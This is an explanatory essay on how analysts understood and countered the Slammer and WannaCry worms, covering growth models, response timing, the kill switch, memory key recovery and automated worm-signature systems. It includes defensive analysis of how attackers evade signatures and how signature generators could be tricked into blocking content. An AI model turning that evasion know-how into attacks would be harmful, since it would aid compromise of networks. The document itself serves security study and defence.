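People who could see only the worm's traffic also made mistakes. At 06:59 Richards (2003), replying to Vig, said that a suspicious ICMP packet had reached a customer's machine just before it began to flood the network. (ICMP is the protocol networks use for error messages and tests such as ping.) More than three hours later, Call (2003) was still asking on the list whether he could filter this "trigger" without blocking all ICMP traffic. The eEye analysis shows that the worm needed no trigger, since it started sending as soon as it was running. Blocking ICMP would have removed a useful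 diagnostic tool with no benefit.

Reading the code didn't answer every question immediately either. H D Moore, who had the disassembly, still wrote that the worm exploited a "(new?)" flaw. Hours earlier, Andy Furnell of the network company Claranet had linked the traffic to Litchfield's published advisory in a message quoted by Rubenstein (2003). On Saturday, CERT/CC thought the worm most likely used two flaws, but by 27 January it had corrected this to one (CERT/CC, 2003).

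The first CERT/CC advisory recommended blocking packets "with both source and destination ports 1434". An administrator who took this literally would have let the worm through, because only its destination port was fixed. The packet that Bacarella recorded, for example, came from source port 3047.

Messages about the worm were also slow to arrive. An archive at MIT stamped each one on arrival, apparently in Eastern time. By those stamps, H D Moore's message took 2 hours 25 minutes to get there, arriving almost nine hours after the worm started. The eEye analysis took nearly seven hours to arrive. Much of the delay may have been because Bugtraq's moderators had to approve messages and it was a weekend. But Ashdown's advice to block the port, which went to the network operators' list, still took over an hour.

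### How the worm grew

Slammer chose addresses at random, which makes its growth fairly easy to calculate. There are 2³² internet addresses of the kind it used, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that *N* machines are vulnerable, that *I* of them already have the worm, and that each infected machine sends *s* packets a second. Each packet has a chance of (*N* − *I*)/2³² of reaching a vulnerable machine that the worm has not yet infected. If *K* stands for *sN*/2³², the number of new infections per second is

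dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I/N)

Here *K* is the number of machines that one copy infects per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. This is the equation for logistic growth. For a worm that starts on one machine, its solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−Kt))

While *I* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*K* seconds. As *I* gets close to *N*, most packets that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that is already infected, so growth levels off.

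Moore and colleagues estimate that an average copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second early on. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, *K* is then about 0.07 per second, so the worm should have doubled about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by the same six researchers, gives a measured doubling time of about 8.5 seconds.

Going from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds each, that is 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes. This estimate is slightly too short, because growth slows towards the end. Under the logistic equation, half the vulnerable machines are infected after 2.3 minutes and 90 percent after 2.7.

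The real worm followed the curve for about 40 seconds, then fell behind because its own packets had filled many of the networks it was using. (Those 40 seconds must start when the worm became visible to the researchers' monitors, because a single copy that doubled every 8.5 seconds would have produced only about 26 copies in that time.) After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million packets a second, so an average address received one every 78 seconds.

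Slammer could send packets so quickly because it never waited for a reply. Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and most addresses never answered. Each copy tried many addresses at once but got through only about six a second. Slammer's single packet needed no connection, so its speed was limited only by how much data the infected machine's network could carry. Moore and colleagues recorded one machine sending 26,000 packets a second.

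Code Red infected about 359,000 machines and, according to "Inside the Slammer Worm", doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, growing from one machine to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, or 11.4 hours. The logistic equation, which accounts for the worm slowing as it runs out of machines to infect, gives 13.3 hours to reach 90 percent of that total. H D Moore published a disassembly of Slammer 6 hours 19 minutes after its first infection. If analysts had published one of Code Red as quickly, the worm would have doubled just over ten times and been on about 1,200 machines, a third of one percent of its eventual total.

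That comparison gives the analysts somewhat too much credit, because people noticed Slammer quickly when it knocked out their networks. By contrast, if 1,200 machines each sent six Code Red probes a second, a network with 65,000 addresses would receive about one probe every nine seconds, which few administrators would notice.

The comparison also depends heavily on the doubling time, and the published figures for both worms don't quite agree. A rate of six probes a second and 359,000 vulnerable machines implies that Code Red doubled every 23 minutes, which would have put it on about 70,000 machines when the disassembly came out. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the printed version of the researchers' article, gives a fitted *K* of 6.7, apparently per minute, which implies a doubling time of 6.2 seconds. The difference hardly matters for Slammer, since the 16 doublings would take 1.7 minutes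 instead of 2.3, but for Code Red it determines whether an analysis finished in six hours comes early or late in the worm's spread.

### How fast a defence would need to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), David Moore, Colleen Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage asked how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. In their model, vulnerable machines become infected and stay infected. Their main example resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. They compared blocking the addresses of infected machines with dropping any packet whose contents match a signature of the worm.

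Defenders had to block each infected machine's address within about 20 minutes of its infection. In the equation's example, *K* is about 0.00084 per second, so one copy infects another machine about every 20 minutes. The outbreak dies out if defenders block each infected machine before it has infected one other on average, and otherwise it grows, however many machines they block. They also have to find and block every infected machine separately.

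Defenders who dropped packets by their contents had about two hours to act. Once they recognise the worm, they can block every copy at once, so they only need to do this before it has infected too many machines. The paper's standard for success was keeping infections below 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Both time limits are for a defence that operates everywhere, and the researchers found containment much harder when only some networks took part.

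By the same reasoning, Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time leaves about 12 seconds for blocking addresses. To keep infections under 1 percent, or 750 machines, a filter would have to be working everywhere within 81 seconds of the first infection. The slides give a similar window of 30 seconds to a minute for defenders to act. Burnett named the port after 50 minutes. Even if he had posted a perfect disassembly in the same message, the number of infected machines would have been almost exactly the same.

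Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could limit a worm this fast. They also warned that fast worms put less popular software at risk, because they can find victims even when few exist. The equation supports this warning. With 20,000 vulnerable machines and the same sending rate, *K* is smaller and the worm doubles every 32 seconds, but it still spreads from one machine to 20,000 in less than eight minutes.

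### What the analysis was still good for

Port filters made networks usable again, although they did not limit the infection. Most of the disruption came from infected machines flooding their own sites' connections. Bank of America lost part of its cash machine network, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. One operator on the NANOG list counted 5.6 million packets for port 1434 at his filter, about 95 percent of everything that reached it.

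Moore and colleagues wrote that many sites began filtering within an hour, but in their slides they put a substantial response at two to three hours. Both are probably right, since the first filters would have had little effect overall. Filtering also caused unusually little disruption, because hardly anyone needed port 1434 across the internet. If the worm had used port 80, which carries web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

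Cleaning up was simple because the worm existed only in memory. Debus (2003), replying to Vig, reported that blocking the port and restarting SQL Server had stopped it. Restarting without first blocking the port or installing the patch achieved very little, because at the worm's peak an unpatched server exposed to the internet would receive another copy within 78 seconds on average. In *Tool*, released 23 hours after the worm started spreading, Maiffret (2003) offered administrators a free program for finding machines on their networks that still had the flaw.

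The disassemblies were most useful for establishing what damage the worm did. By 07:50 Stewart had seen no new files on his server, but he had looked at one machine at three in the morning and said he couldn't be certain. At 11:17 Tiric (2003) confirmed the outbreak from Toronto on Bugtraq and hoped that somebody would reverse engineer the worm and explain exactly what it did. Fifty minutes later, cstone reported that it only sent itself to other machines. The eEye analysis reached the same conclusion and found no back door.

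Analysts could check this completely because the program was only 376 bytes long. The worm read a clock, which was the sign of a hidden trigger in the first section's toy worm, but it used the result only to choose its first address. No copy would therefore start deleting databases a week later. Marcos Della (2003), who posted links to three disassemblies on the NANOG list that afternoon, remarked that operators could have been explaining to customers why their data had disappeared. If the worm had carried instructions to delete data, reading them six hours later would have saved very little of it.

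The code also showed why nobody could count the victims. The worm calculated each address by multiplying the previous number by 214,013, adding a fixed number and keeping the remainder after division by 2³². If it had added the number its author evidently intended, it would have reached every address on the internet before repeating. But the author wrote a negative number incorrectly and mistakenly left an old value in part of the processor's memory, so the number added was always a multiple of 4.

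Because 214,013 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, neither the multiplication nor the addition could change the remainder left when the worm's number was divided by 4. The last part of that number became the first part of the internet address, so a copy that began with an address starting with 13 could go on to addresses starting with 17 or 21, but never 14 or 15.

Each copy was restricted to a limited list of addresses, so many copies never sent a packet to the networks that researchers were watching. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and had to treat this as a minimum. Anyone who monitored one large network could list the machines infected by earlier worms, but a server infected with Slammer might never contact that network, so checking machines directly became more important. The mistakes that limited each copy's list barely slowed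 the worm, because copies started from different numbers and together covered the whole internet. For the same reason, the researchers could still estimate the total rate at which the worm sent packets.

Analysts could learn something from the code about where the worm came from, but not who wrote it. On 29 January Litchfield (2003) wrote in *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* that his own published demonstration of the flaw had been the worm author's template. He recognised several of its memory addresses and other details in the worm. Slammer had no names or comments, whereas the routines in Morris's worm had kept the names he gave them. Moore and colleagues could say only that Slammer's author was a decent but unremarkable programmer.

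Slammer never stopped sending, and the flood drew attention to it. Moore and colleagues' most worrying point is that a worm which stopped sending after ten minutes could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do damage later. They think people would have taken hours or days to identify such an attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

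## What did analysts learn about WannaCry on the first day?

WannaCry encrypted the files on the Windows computers it infected and displayed a ransom note for $300 in Bitcoin. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and the courier FedEx, among many others. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, stopped it by registering an internet domain (a name such as example.com) that infected machines were trying to reach. He learned that this had worked more than two hours later.

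The malware had two main parts, ransomware and a worm. The ransomware encrypted files so that criminals could sell victims the key. The worm broke into Windows computers over port 445 through a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the service they use to share files. It used EternalBlue, an attack program developed by the US National Security Agency, and a back door called DoublePulsar. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked both the month before.

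### Friday 12 May

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had some of the earliest traces. Lee, Mercer and colleagues there analysed records of domain lookups and of traffic reaching decoy machines. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, dated the first public reports. The best account of the afternoon is MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which Hutchins wrote under his pen name. The registration time of 15:03 comes from an encyclopedia article, *WannaCry ransomware attack*, and is less reliable than the other evidence.

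| UTC | What happened | Kind of evidence | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:24 | First lookups of an odd, unregistered domain | Network data | Lee and colleagues |
| Just before 09:00 | Scanning of decoy machines rises | Network data | Lee and colleagues |
| About 11:00 | Twitter users report attacks, first on Spanish companies | Victims' reports | Recorded Future |
| About 13:30 | Hutchins sees reports from NHS sites and soon gets a sample | Victims' reports | MalwareTech |
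| 15:03 | Hutchins registers the domain | Running the sample | *WannaCry ransomware attack* |
| 17:23 | Hutchins asks an employee to check the worm's code | Reading the code | MalwareTech |
| About 17:28 | The employee wrongly says that the registration set off the encryption | Reading the code | MalwareTech |
| Soon afterwards | Hutchins confirms that the registration stopped the malware | Running the sample | MalwareTech |

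Based on network logs, Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, thought the worm might have begun to spread as early as 11 May, according to Information Security Buzz.

It is harder to establish the hour at which the first analyses were published. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, first released *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) on 12 May, and the security company Rapid7 (2017) posted advice the same day. The Talos analysis was out by 12:04 UTC on Saturday, when Hutchins published a link to it. Microsoft (2017) also published an early analysis during the attack but later revised it. The revised version lists a second domain that analysts first saw on 14 May, so it is not reliable evidence of what Microsoft knew on the Friday.

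### Hutchins registered first and understood later

After lunch, Hutchins found the threat-sharing platform he followed full of reports from NHS sites. Because so many places had been hit at once, he thought the attack must be spreading by some means other than email. Another researcher, known as Kafeine, gave him a sample. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a long, random-looking domain that nobody owned, and he promptly registered it.

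He tracked botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and routinely registered such domains, including several thousand in the previous year. Criminals often send orders to infected machines through a domain. An analyst who owns the domain can point it at a server called a sinkhole and count the machines that connect. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that this practice was so common that someone was bound to register the WannaCry domain.

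While the registration was taking effect, Hutchins ran the sample again. It encrypted the dummy files on his test machine and then began contacting random addresses on port 445. He posted this on Twitter and asked others to confirm it. A few seconds after the domain went live, a Talos analyst asked him for the sample but couldn't get it to do anything. The same file had just encrypted Hutchins's dummy files, but its domain was now registered. Hutchins noticed the difference but didn't investigate, because his sinkhole servers were close to their limit.

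At 17:23 Hutchins asked an employee to read the code, but only to check whether the domain would change over time, as domains do in some malware. About five minutes later, the employee reported that registering the domain had triggered the ransomware, which would have meant that they had encrypted everybody's files. Then Kafeine sent Hutchins a tweet by Darien Huss, of the security company Proofpoint, who had concluded that registering the domain had stopped the ransomware.

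The program tries to connect to the domain. If the connection succeeds, it exits, and if the connection fails, it goes on to infect and encrypt. Anyone who confuses the two branches would conclude that a successful connection triggers the infection. At first, Hutchins couldn't tell from Huss's screenshot which branch was which, because he didn't know what the surrounding code did with the result of the connection attempt.

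He settled it by experiment. He ran the sample and nothing happened. Then he changed a setting on the test machine so that the connection to the domain would fail, ran the sample again, and lost his test files. Only the connection differed between the two runs, which is good evidence that it caused the different results. Afterwards he read the code himself as a further check.

Other accounts put these events in a different order. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017), Neino told Congress that his company, which employed Hutchins, found what looked like an anti-detection mechanism while investigating the code and then registered the domain. He put this at about 14:00 UTC. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* places the registration after Hutchins's tweet about scanning. Hutchins's version is more credible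 because he wrote it the next day and included an embarrassing false alarm that he had no reason to invent. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) also concedes that its staff did not initially assume the domain was a kill switch, and Hutchins later told TechCentral, "we didn't know that we'd stopped it".

### What the registration did and didn't stop

WannaCry checked the domain only when it started. Copies already running could go on scanning, but each new copy they installed on another machine connected to the domain and quit. That probably explains why lookups of the domain peaked a little after 17:00, about two hours after Hutchins registered it.

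The registration did not restore files that were already encrypted or protect computers that could not reach the domain. Many organisations send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server, and both Microsoft and the defence company BAE Systems found that the worm couldn't use one. Administrators usually block any domain that malware contacts, but blocking this one would have let the ransomware run, so Microsoft told them not to. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked it for a time anyway.

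The sinkhole also gave analysts their first, unreliable count of victims. Hutchins remembered 5,000 or 6,000 systems connecting at once and 200,000 within an hour. Kryptos Logic later reported about 100,000 distinct internet addresses over the first two days, so the 200,000 was probably a count of connections. But many computers can share one address, so counting addresses understates the number of victims. The company estimated that the kill switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks, but this estimate depends partly on a guess about how often people restart their computers.

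Nobody could tell from the code why the worm's creators had included the check. They may have wanted a way to stop the worm if they lost control of it. Hutchins came to think it was a clumsy defence against analysts. Some automated test systems answer every domain lookup, even for domains that don't exist, so a program can detect them by looking up a name that should get no answer. The Necurs trojan does this with five random names. WannaCry used one fixed name, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach the domain exited, as it would have in one of those test systems.

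### An attack that analysts already knew

WannaCry's main file was about 3.7 million bytes long, almost 10,000 times the size of Slammer. Much of that was bundled software, including Tor, which hides where traffic goes. The part that broke into other machines was largely familiar to analysts.

About a month before the outbreak, dozens of engineers at the security company Alert Logic worked in shifts for 36 hours on the leaked NSA code (Dave, 2017, *They predicted the 'WannaCry' ransomware cyberattack, so how come few listened?*, Los Angeles Times). On 21 April, a researcher using the name zerosum0x0 published a reverse-engineered version of EternalBlue. Programmers on an open-source project built on that version and updated their own Python version on 9 May. BAE Systems found that WannaCry's network messages were identical to those in the published code. It concluded that whoever wrote WannaCry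 had copied them, most likely without understanding how the exploit worked.

The published research therefore helped analysts recognise the attack instead of working it out from nothing, much as a reader of the Morris worm could recognise a library routine. It also gave the worm's authors work they could use instead of doing it themselves. If they did use the 9 May version, they released the worm within three days, which would fit BAE Systems' suggestion that it escaped during testing. By then, Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days, since 14 March.

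Analysts also shared samples quickly. Kafeine gave one to Hutchins, who passed it to Talos the same afternoon. US-CERT (2017) later published its code analysis team's signature for the ransomware, dated 12 May. Analysts also used one kind of evidence to find another. IBM researchers saw in the code that the worm generated random addresses to scan, then checked their network data and found a spike in scanning of ports 139 and 445, which Windows uses for file sharing.

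### The email that nobody found

At first, many people believed that WannaCry arrived by email. Rapid7 wrote on the first day that it was probably still spreading by phishing (messages that trick people into opening something harmful) as well as by the worm. Microsoft had no evidence of how the attack had started but called email one of two "highly possible" explanations. An article in Security Magazine called the attacks "almost certainly initiated by phish emails". The article took US-CERT's recommendations as confirmation, but advice to be careful with email is not evidence that an attack came that way.

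It was easy to assume, wrongly, that WannaCry arrived by email, since most ransomware does. Criminals were sending out large amounts of email carrying another ransomware, Jaff, at around the same time. McNeil admits in *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?* that his company, Malwarebytes, made the same mistake. Its staff searched their email records all weekend for a message carrying WannaCry and found none.

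The code showed how WannaCry spread from one machine to the next, but not how the first copy got in. McNeil concluded that the attackers had looked for machines with SMB exposed to the internet and broken into those directly. He inferred this from network recordings, the leaked tools and reports that staff had arrived at work to find their machines already infected, but acknowledged that he lacked definitive proof. BAE Systems still called the entry route unknown. Writing for the security company Sophos a week after the outbreak, Brenner said in *WannaCry* only that the attack "probably didn't start" with a phishing email.

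An administrator who believed WannaCry spread by email might have spent Friday warning staff about attachments, which would not have protected an unpatched computer that other infected machines could reach.

The Talos analysts also revised their published analysis. Security Affairs quotes an early version that described the worm as "simply scanning accessible servers". The later version says the worm mainly broke in with EternalBlue, and used the DoublePulsar back door if it was already installed. Both versions were useful warnings to close port 445, but only the later one explains why machines without the back door were also in danger.

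After WannaCry and Nyetya, another destructive outbreak, Talos explained how it decides what to publish while it is still investigating. Olney, in *On Conveying Doubt*, argues that customers have to make decisions before analysts are certain, so analysts should publish early and state how sure they are. During Nyetya, for example, customers wanted to know whether paying would get their data back. Talos had not proved that it wouldn't, but said with high confidence that the attackers meant to destroy data, not make money. Olney sets out three levels:

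| Wording | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|
| Low confidence, possible, unlikely | Below 35% |
| Moderate confidence, probable, likely | 35% to 69% |
| High confidence, highly probable, highly likely | Above 70% |

Microsoft's phrase "highly possible" is not in this table, and a reader could have taken it to mean almost anything. The table also has a weakness, which is that it treats the likelihood of a claim and the quality of the evidence for it as the same thing. On 12 May, analysts had good general reasons to expect that WannaCry had arrived by email but no specific evidence that it had, and a single percentage would have hidden that difference.

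### Altered copies

Kaspersky saw the first working altered copy on a customer's machine in Russia at 01:53 UTC on Sunday 14 May, about 35 hours after Hutchins registered the first domain. Suiche (2017), in *WannaCry*, reports that he received the copy from another researcher, found its new domain in less than a minute and registered it. Hutchins had needed hours to find out what the first domain did, but Suiche already knew what to look for. Suiche says that registering the new domain stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the copy further.

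A second altered copy had no working domain check. Suiche concluded that somebody had edited the compiled program instead of compiling a new one, because the code for handling a successful connection was still there and the spacing of the data around it had not changed. The copy could still spread, but it couldn't encrypt anything because its ransomware archive was damaged. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and none of Kaspersky's customers had been infected with it.

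On 15 May the security company Check Point registered a third domain, which received about one connection a second, according to its *WannaCry* (2017). Apart from the domain, the code in that copy of the worm was similar to the earlier versions. Kryptos Logic says the later domains saw very little spreading, which is hard to reconcile with Suiche's 10,000 machines unless the company means little compared with the first wave. Kryptos Logic also wondered why anyone who had bothered to edit the program would leave a kill switch in it.

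Anyone who edited the program could change or remove the check without stopping the worm, as the damaged copy showed. The invariant was the flaw in SMB, which every copy needed.

### Keys left in memory

The most useful discovery for people whose files were already encrypted came several days later. WannaCry created a new pair of RSA keys on each computer. RSA is an encryption method based on two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key, which locks data, contains their product, *n*. The private key, which unlocks it, is easy to calculate from *p* and *q*, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate it from *n* alone when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

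For example, if *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, *n* is 33. The number 4 is locked by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 31. It is unlocked by raising 31 to the seventh power and keeping the remainder in the same way, which gives 4. The 7 is the private part. It is chosen using the primes, so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 20.

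WannaCry encrypted each private key with the attackers' public key before saving it to disk, so that only they could recover it. It then called Windows functions to discard the original. Adrien Guinet, of the French company Quarkslab, reverse engineered the encryption component and found that these functions released the key's memory without erasing its two primes, as he describes in *wannakey*. His tool, WannaKey, searches the memory of the running ransomware for the primes and rebuilds the private key. The search is practical because the matching public key is still on disk, so the tool can test each candidate by checking whether it divides that key's modulus, *n*.

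Guinet stressed that the attackers had used the Windows functions properly, so this was not really their mistake. The tool can't work on Windows 10, which erases the primes, but WannaCry's exploit didn't work there either.

WannaKey came out on 18 May, and at first people thought it worked only on Windows XP. Other tools also rejected the key file it produced because the format was faulty. Benjamin Delpy used Guinet's method in a second tool, WanaKiwi, which also decrypts the files. Suiche describes testing it with him in another post called *WannaCry*. The two had spent the week reverse engineering the malware, and their notes on its file formats helped them fix the key file problem. They confirmed that WanaKiwi worked on 32-bit versions of Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows 7, and inferred that it would work on the versions in between. Supporting Windows 7 made a large difference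 because most of the infected machines ran it.

Suiche opened his post by telling victims in capital letters not to reboot. Restarting a computer clears its memory, including the primes, and other programs may eventually overwrite them even if the computer stays on. Restarting the server had been part of removing Slammer. Suiche published his advice on 19 May, when the first victims were reaching the ransom note's one-week deadline, and it could help only those who had left an infected machine running since the attack.

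## How does an analysis become a defence for other machines?

Hutchins protected computers all over the world by registering one domain, but few worms contain a kill switch that an outsider can trigger. Usually somebody has to turn what analysts have learned into a rule that other machines can apply to traffic automatically. The rule has to rely on some feature of the attack, and there are three main candidates.

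| The rule relies on | Example | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A byte pattern in the worm | Drop any packet containing a certain string of 40 bytes | Change those bytes |
| A behaviour of the worm | Cut off a machine that suddenly contacts hundreds of strangers | Spread slowly, or only to the victim's usual contacts |
| The vulnerability the worm uses | Drop requests too long for the faulty program to hold | Use a different vulnerability |

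Behaviour rules need the least analysis, because the defender doesn't have to know what is in the worm's code. *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching* (Chen and Heidemann, 2004) describes a system for routers that compares the port numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. If a machine receives a connection on port 445 and then starts opening connections to port 445 on other machines, it may have just been infected. The system doesn't need the contents of the packets, so a worm can't evade it by changing its code. But a mail server also receives and opens connections on one port all day, so a rule like this needs another condition to exclude such servers.

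Another behaviour rule limits how quickly a machine can open new connections. Singh, Estan and colleagues point out in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004) that this slows a worm without stopping it, and that rules against scanning miss email worms, which take their targets from the victim's address book. When a scanning rule does work, it gives defenders only the addresses of infected machines, which they then have to block one by one. The quarantine study by Moore and colleagues found that this leaves far less time to react than a byte signature does.

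### How often a pattern turns up by chance

To make a signature by hand, an analyst isolates the worm, decompiles it, looks for code that never varies and checks that the chosen bytes do not also appear in harmless traffic. This check matters because a filter that drops harmless traffic on a busy network can do more harm than the worm. Singh and colleagues say that the whole process takes hours or even days.

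For random traffic the risk is easy to calculate. A byte has 256 possible values, so a pattern of *n* bytes matches at any given position with a probability of 1 in 256ⁿ. In *T* bytes of traffic there are about *T* positions where a match could start, so the expected number of false matches is

T / 256ⁿ

Singh and colleagues' system examined roughly one terabyte (10¹² bytes) a day on a university network. A 4-byte pattern has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so in that much traffic it would turn up by chance about 233 times a day, and an administrator who chose it would have to deal with that many false alarms. An 8-byte pattern would turn up by chance about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times a day, or about once every 50,000 years.

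The formula greatly underestimates how often some strings appear in real traffic, because computers constantly send one another the same phrases. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song looked for the longest string shared by every copy of an attack on a web server. It was "HTTP/1.1" and the line ending after it, ten bytes in all. The string matched 92.5 percent of the harmless web traffic in their test, because web browsers at the time normally sent it with their requests. By the formula, a given ten-byte string should almost never appear in a terabyte of traffic.

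The formula can also overestimate false alarms. The best single string for the same attack was two bytes of a memory address that the attack needed. About 1.5 percent of random 1,000-byte messages would contain those two bytes, but they appeared in only 0.008 percent of the real web traffic, probably because web requests are mostly text and neither byte is an ordinary text character. In a second test, on traffic to a server that looks up domain names, a three-byte string caused about 140 times as many false alarms as a two-byte one. The three-byte string began with two zeros, which are very common in that kind of traffic.

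A signature's length is a poor guide to how often it will raise false alarms, so the analyst has to test it on recorded traffic. Even a good result applies only to the traffic in the recording.

### Letting a program find the pattern

Researchers began to automate this work in the 1990s. Singh and colleagues describe an early system that IBM used commercially. It let a virus infect decoy programs, compared the infected parts, and picked the shared string least likely to occur in ordinary software. This saved the analyst a lot of reading, but someone still had to find the virus first.

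Their own system, EarlyBird, does not need a specimen. It relies on the fact that a spreading worm sends the same bytes from many machines to many others, which ordinary traffic rarely does. It processes each packet as follows:

1. It takes every run of 40 consecutive bytes and reduces each run to a short number called a fingerprint. Identical runs always give the same fingerprint. It also includes the destination port in the calculation.
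2. It keeps only the fingerprints whose last six binary digits are zero, which is about one in 64, and ignores the others.
3. It counts how often each remaining fingerprint appears within a minute. Those that appear more than three times go on to the next step.
4. It counts how many different machines have sent those bytes and how many have received them. It keeps these counts for several hours.
5. When both counts pass 30, it reports the bytes as a signature, unless they are on a list of strings known to be harmless.

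Including the port in step 1 prevents a common kind of false alarm. Two people who open the same web page receive identical packets, but each browser picks its own port for the reply, so their fingerprints differ. A worm normally has to send every copy to the port of the program it attacks. (The Witty worm of 2004 was an exception. It could arrive on any port, provided that it came from a particular one, and the researchers had to add a second table to catch it.)

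Step 2 is there because a packet of 1,000 bytes contains 961 runs, too many for the researchers' computer to track. If it had skipped runs at random, it would have missed most appearances of each string and taken longer to notice a worm. Choosing by fingerprint means that it tracks some strings every time and others never. A worm escapes only if none of its runs has a suitable fingerprint, so the chance of catching one with *x* unvarying bytes is about

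1 − e^(−(x − 39)/64)

For Slammer's 376 bytes this is 99.5 percent. For 100 bytes it is 61 percent (the paper prints 55, apparently by mistake).

The threshold of 30 in step 5 makes detection slower but more accurate. With a threshold of two, EarlyBird recognised Slammer's traffic within one second, but after ten minutes it had also reported more than 1,000 different strings, most of them probably harmless. With a threshold of 30, it took up to five seconds to find Slammer and reported only five or six strings, two of which belonged to live worms. When the researchers replayed recorded traffic with a threshold of ten, EarlyBird reported 11 strings. Three came from known worms, four probably came from other worms or scans, and four were harmless fragments such as mail headers.

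EarlyBird ran for eight months on part of the campus network of the University of California, San Diego, watching about 5,000 machines. It found the Blaster, MyDoom, Sasser and Kibvu.B worms before anybody had published signatures for them. Kibvu.B spread so quietly that it made only 37 attempts to infect other machines in the first 40 minutes, which was just enough to pass the threshold. (The paper puts this in May 2003, but the signature it prints is stamped May 2004.)

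Some false alarms came from common message formats. Mail and web headers, in over 2,000 combinations, caused more than 99 percent of these, and the researchers configured the system to ignore them. Spam also triggered false alarms, as did popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which many machines send pieces of one file to many others, much as a worm spreads.

The number of worms EarlyBird missed is harder to determine, and the paper gives no percentage. The system found every outbreak reported on public security mailing lists during the trial. The researchers also compared its results on recorded traffic with more than 340 existing worm signatures and found no missed worms. Neither check would reveal a worm that nobody else had noticed. The checks were also of little use for finding missed slow worms, and the researchers acknowledge that EarlyBird had no chance of detecting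 a worm seen less than once a minute.

EarlyBird would have had little time to stop Slammer when the worm first appeared. The five seconds were measured when Slammer was already everywhere. On the first day the worm chose addresses at random, and about 75,000 machines were vulnerable, so a network with 5,000 addresses would have received one packet for roughly every 15 machines infected. It would have received packets from 30 different machines once about 450 were infected, some 75 seconds after the worm started. By the same growth curve, a filter had to be working everywhere within 81 seconds to keep the worm below 1 percent of vulnerable machines. That would have left about six seconds to send the signature to the rest of the internet and install it.

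Ten networks of that size could have done it sooner by pooling their counts, since together they would have seen 30 infected machines after about 47 seconds. Kim and Karp (2004) designed *Autograph* for this kind of cooperation. Its monitors share reports of machines that are scanning the network, and in simulations based on recorded traffic, sharing produced signatures for new worms faster. Like the San Diego group, Kim and Karp found that making signatures earlier makes them less specific.

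Autograph first picks out machines whose connection attempts keep failing, then looks for repeated content in their traffic. According to Singh and colleagues, it therefore can't detect worms that spread by email. It would also have missed Slammer, which never opened a connection and so never had one fail. Singh and colleagues had a competing system, but the point follows from Autograph's design.

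A program like EarlyBird can issue a signature without anyone reading the code, and an attacker can exploit that. Singh and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen a document before its release. By sending passages from it between many machines, as a worm would, that person could get the defence to block the document when it came out. They suggest that the system could first slow traffic that matches a new signature, and block it only if the matching string keeps spreading. This would help with accidental false alarms more than with a patient attacker, who can keep the string spreading.

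### Worms that re-encode themselves

EarlyBird needs a run of 40 bytes that stays the same between copies of a worm. A worm that re-encodes itself before each new infection may not have one. Newsome and colleagues considered it pure luck that worms weren't already doing this routinely, since virus authors did and free software for it was available.

They also saw why such a worm would be easier to recognise than a virus. A virus stays on a disk until someone runs it, so its author can scramble practically everything in it. A worm has to get into a running program through a flaw, and the flaw determines part of the message. The program may reach its faulty code only if the request contains certain words in the right places. Many attacks, like the Morris worm's attack on the finger service, also take over a program by overwriting the address of its next instruction, and few replacement addresses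 work. For Code Red, only six would have worked on both of the earliest releases of Windows 2000. The researchers examined more than 15 vulnerabilities and found that nearly all required some fixed content, though they did not claim that every vulnerability does.

These invariants are often short and scattered through the message, so Polygraph combines several of them in one signature. It takes a collection of suspicious messages and a collection of normal ones, finds strings that recur in the suspicious ones, and builds three kinds of signature from them. The first requires all the strings in any order, and the second requires them in a particular order. The third scores each string by how much more common it is in the suspicious messages than in the normal ones, and raises an alarm when a message's total score is high enough.

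When Polygraph looks for strings in a particular order, it favours bytes that sit next to each other. The researchers' example shows why. The letters o, n, e and z, in that order but with anything in between, appear in 54.8 percent of random messages of 1,000 bytes. The unbroken word "two" appears in about 0.006 percent, although it is one letter shorter. (The paper prints 0.0000595 percent, having evidently written the probability, 0.0000595, as a percentage.)

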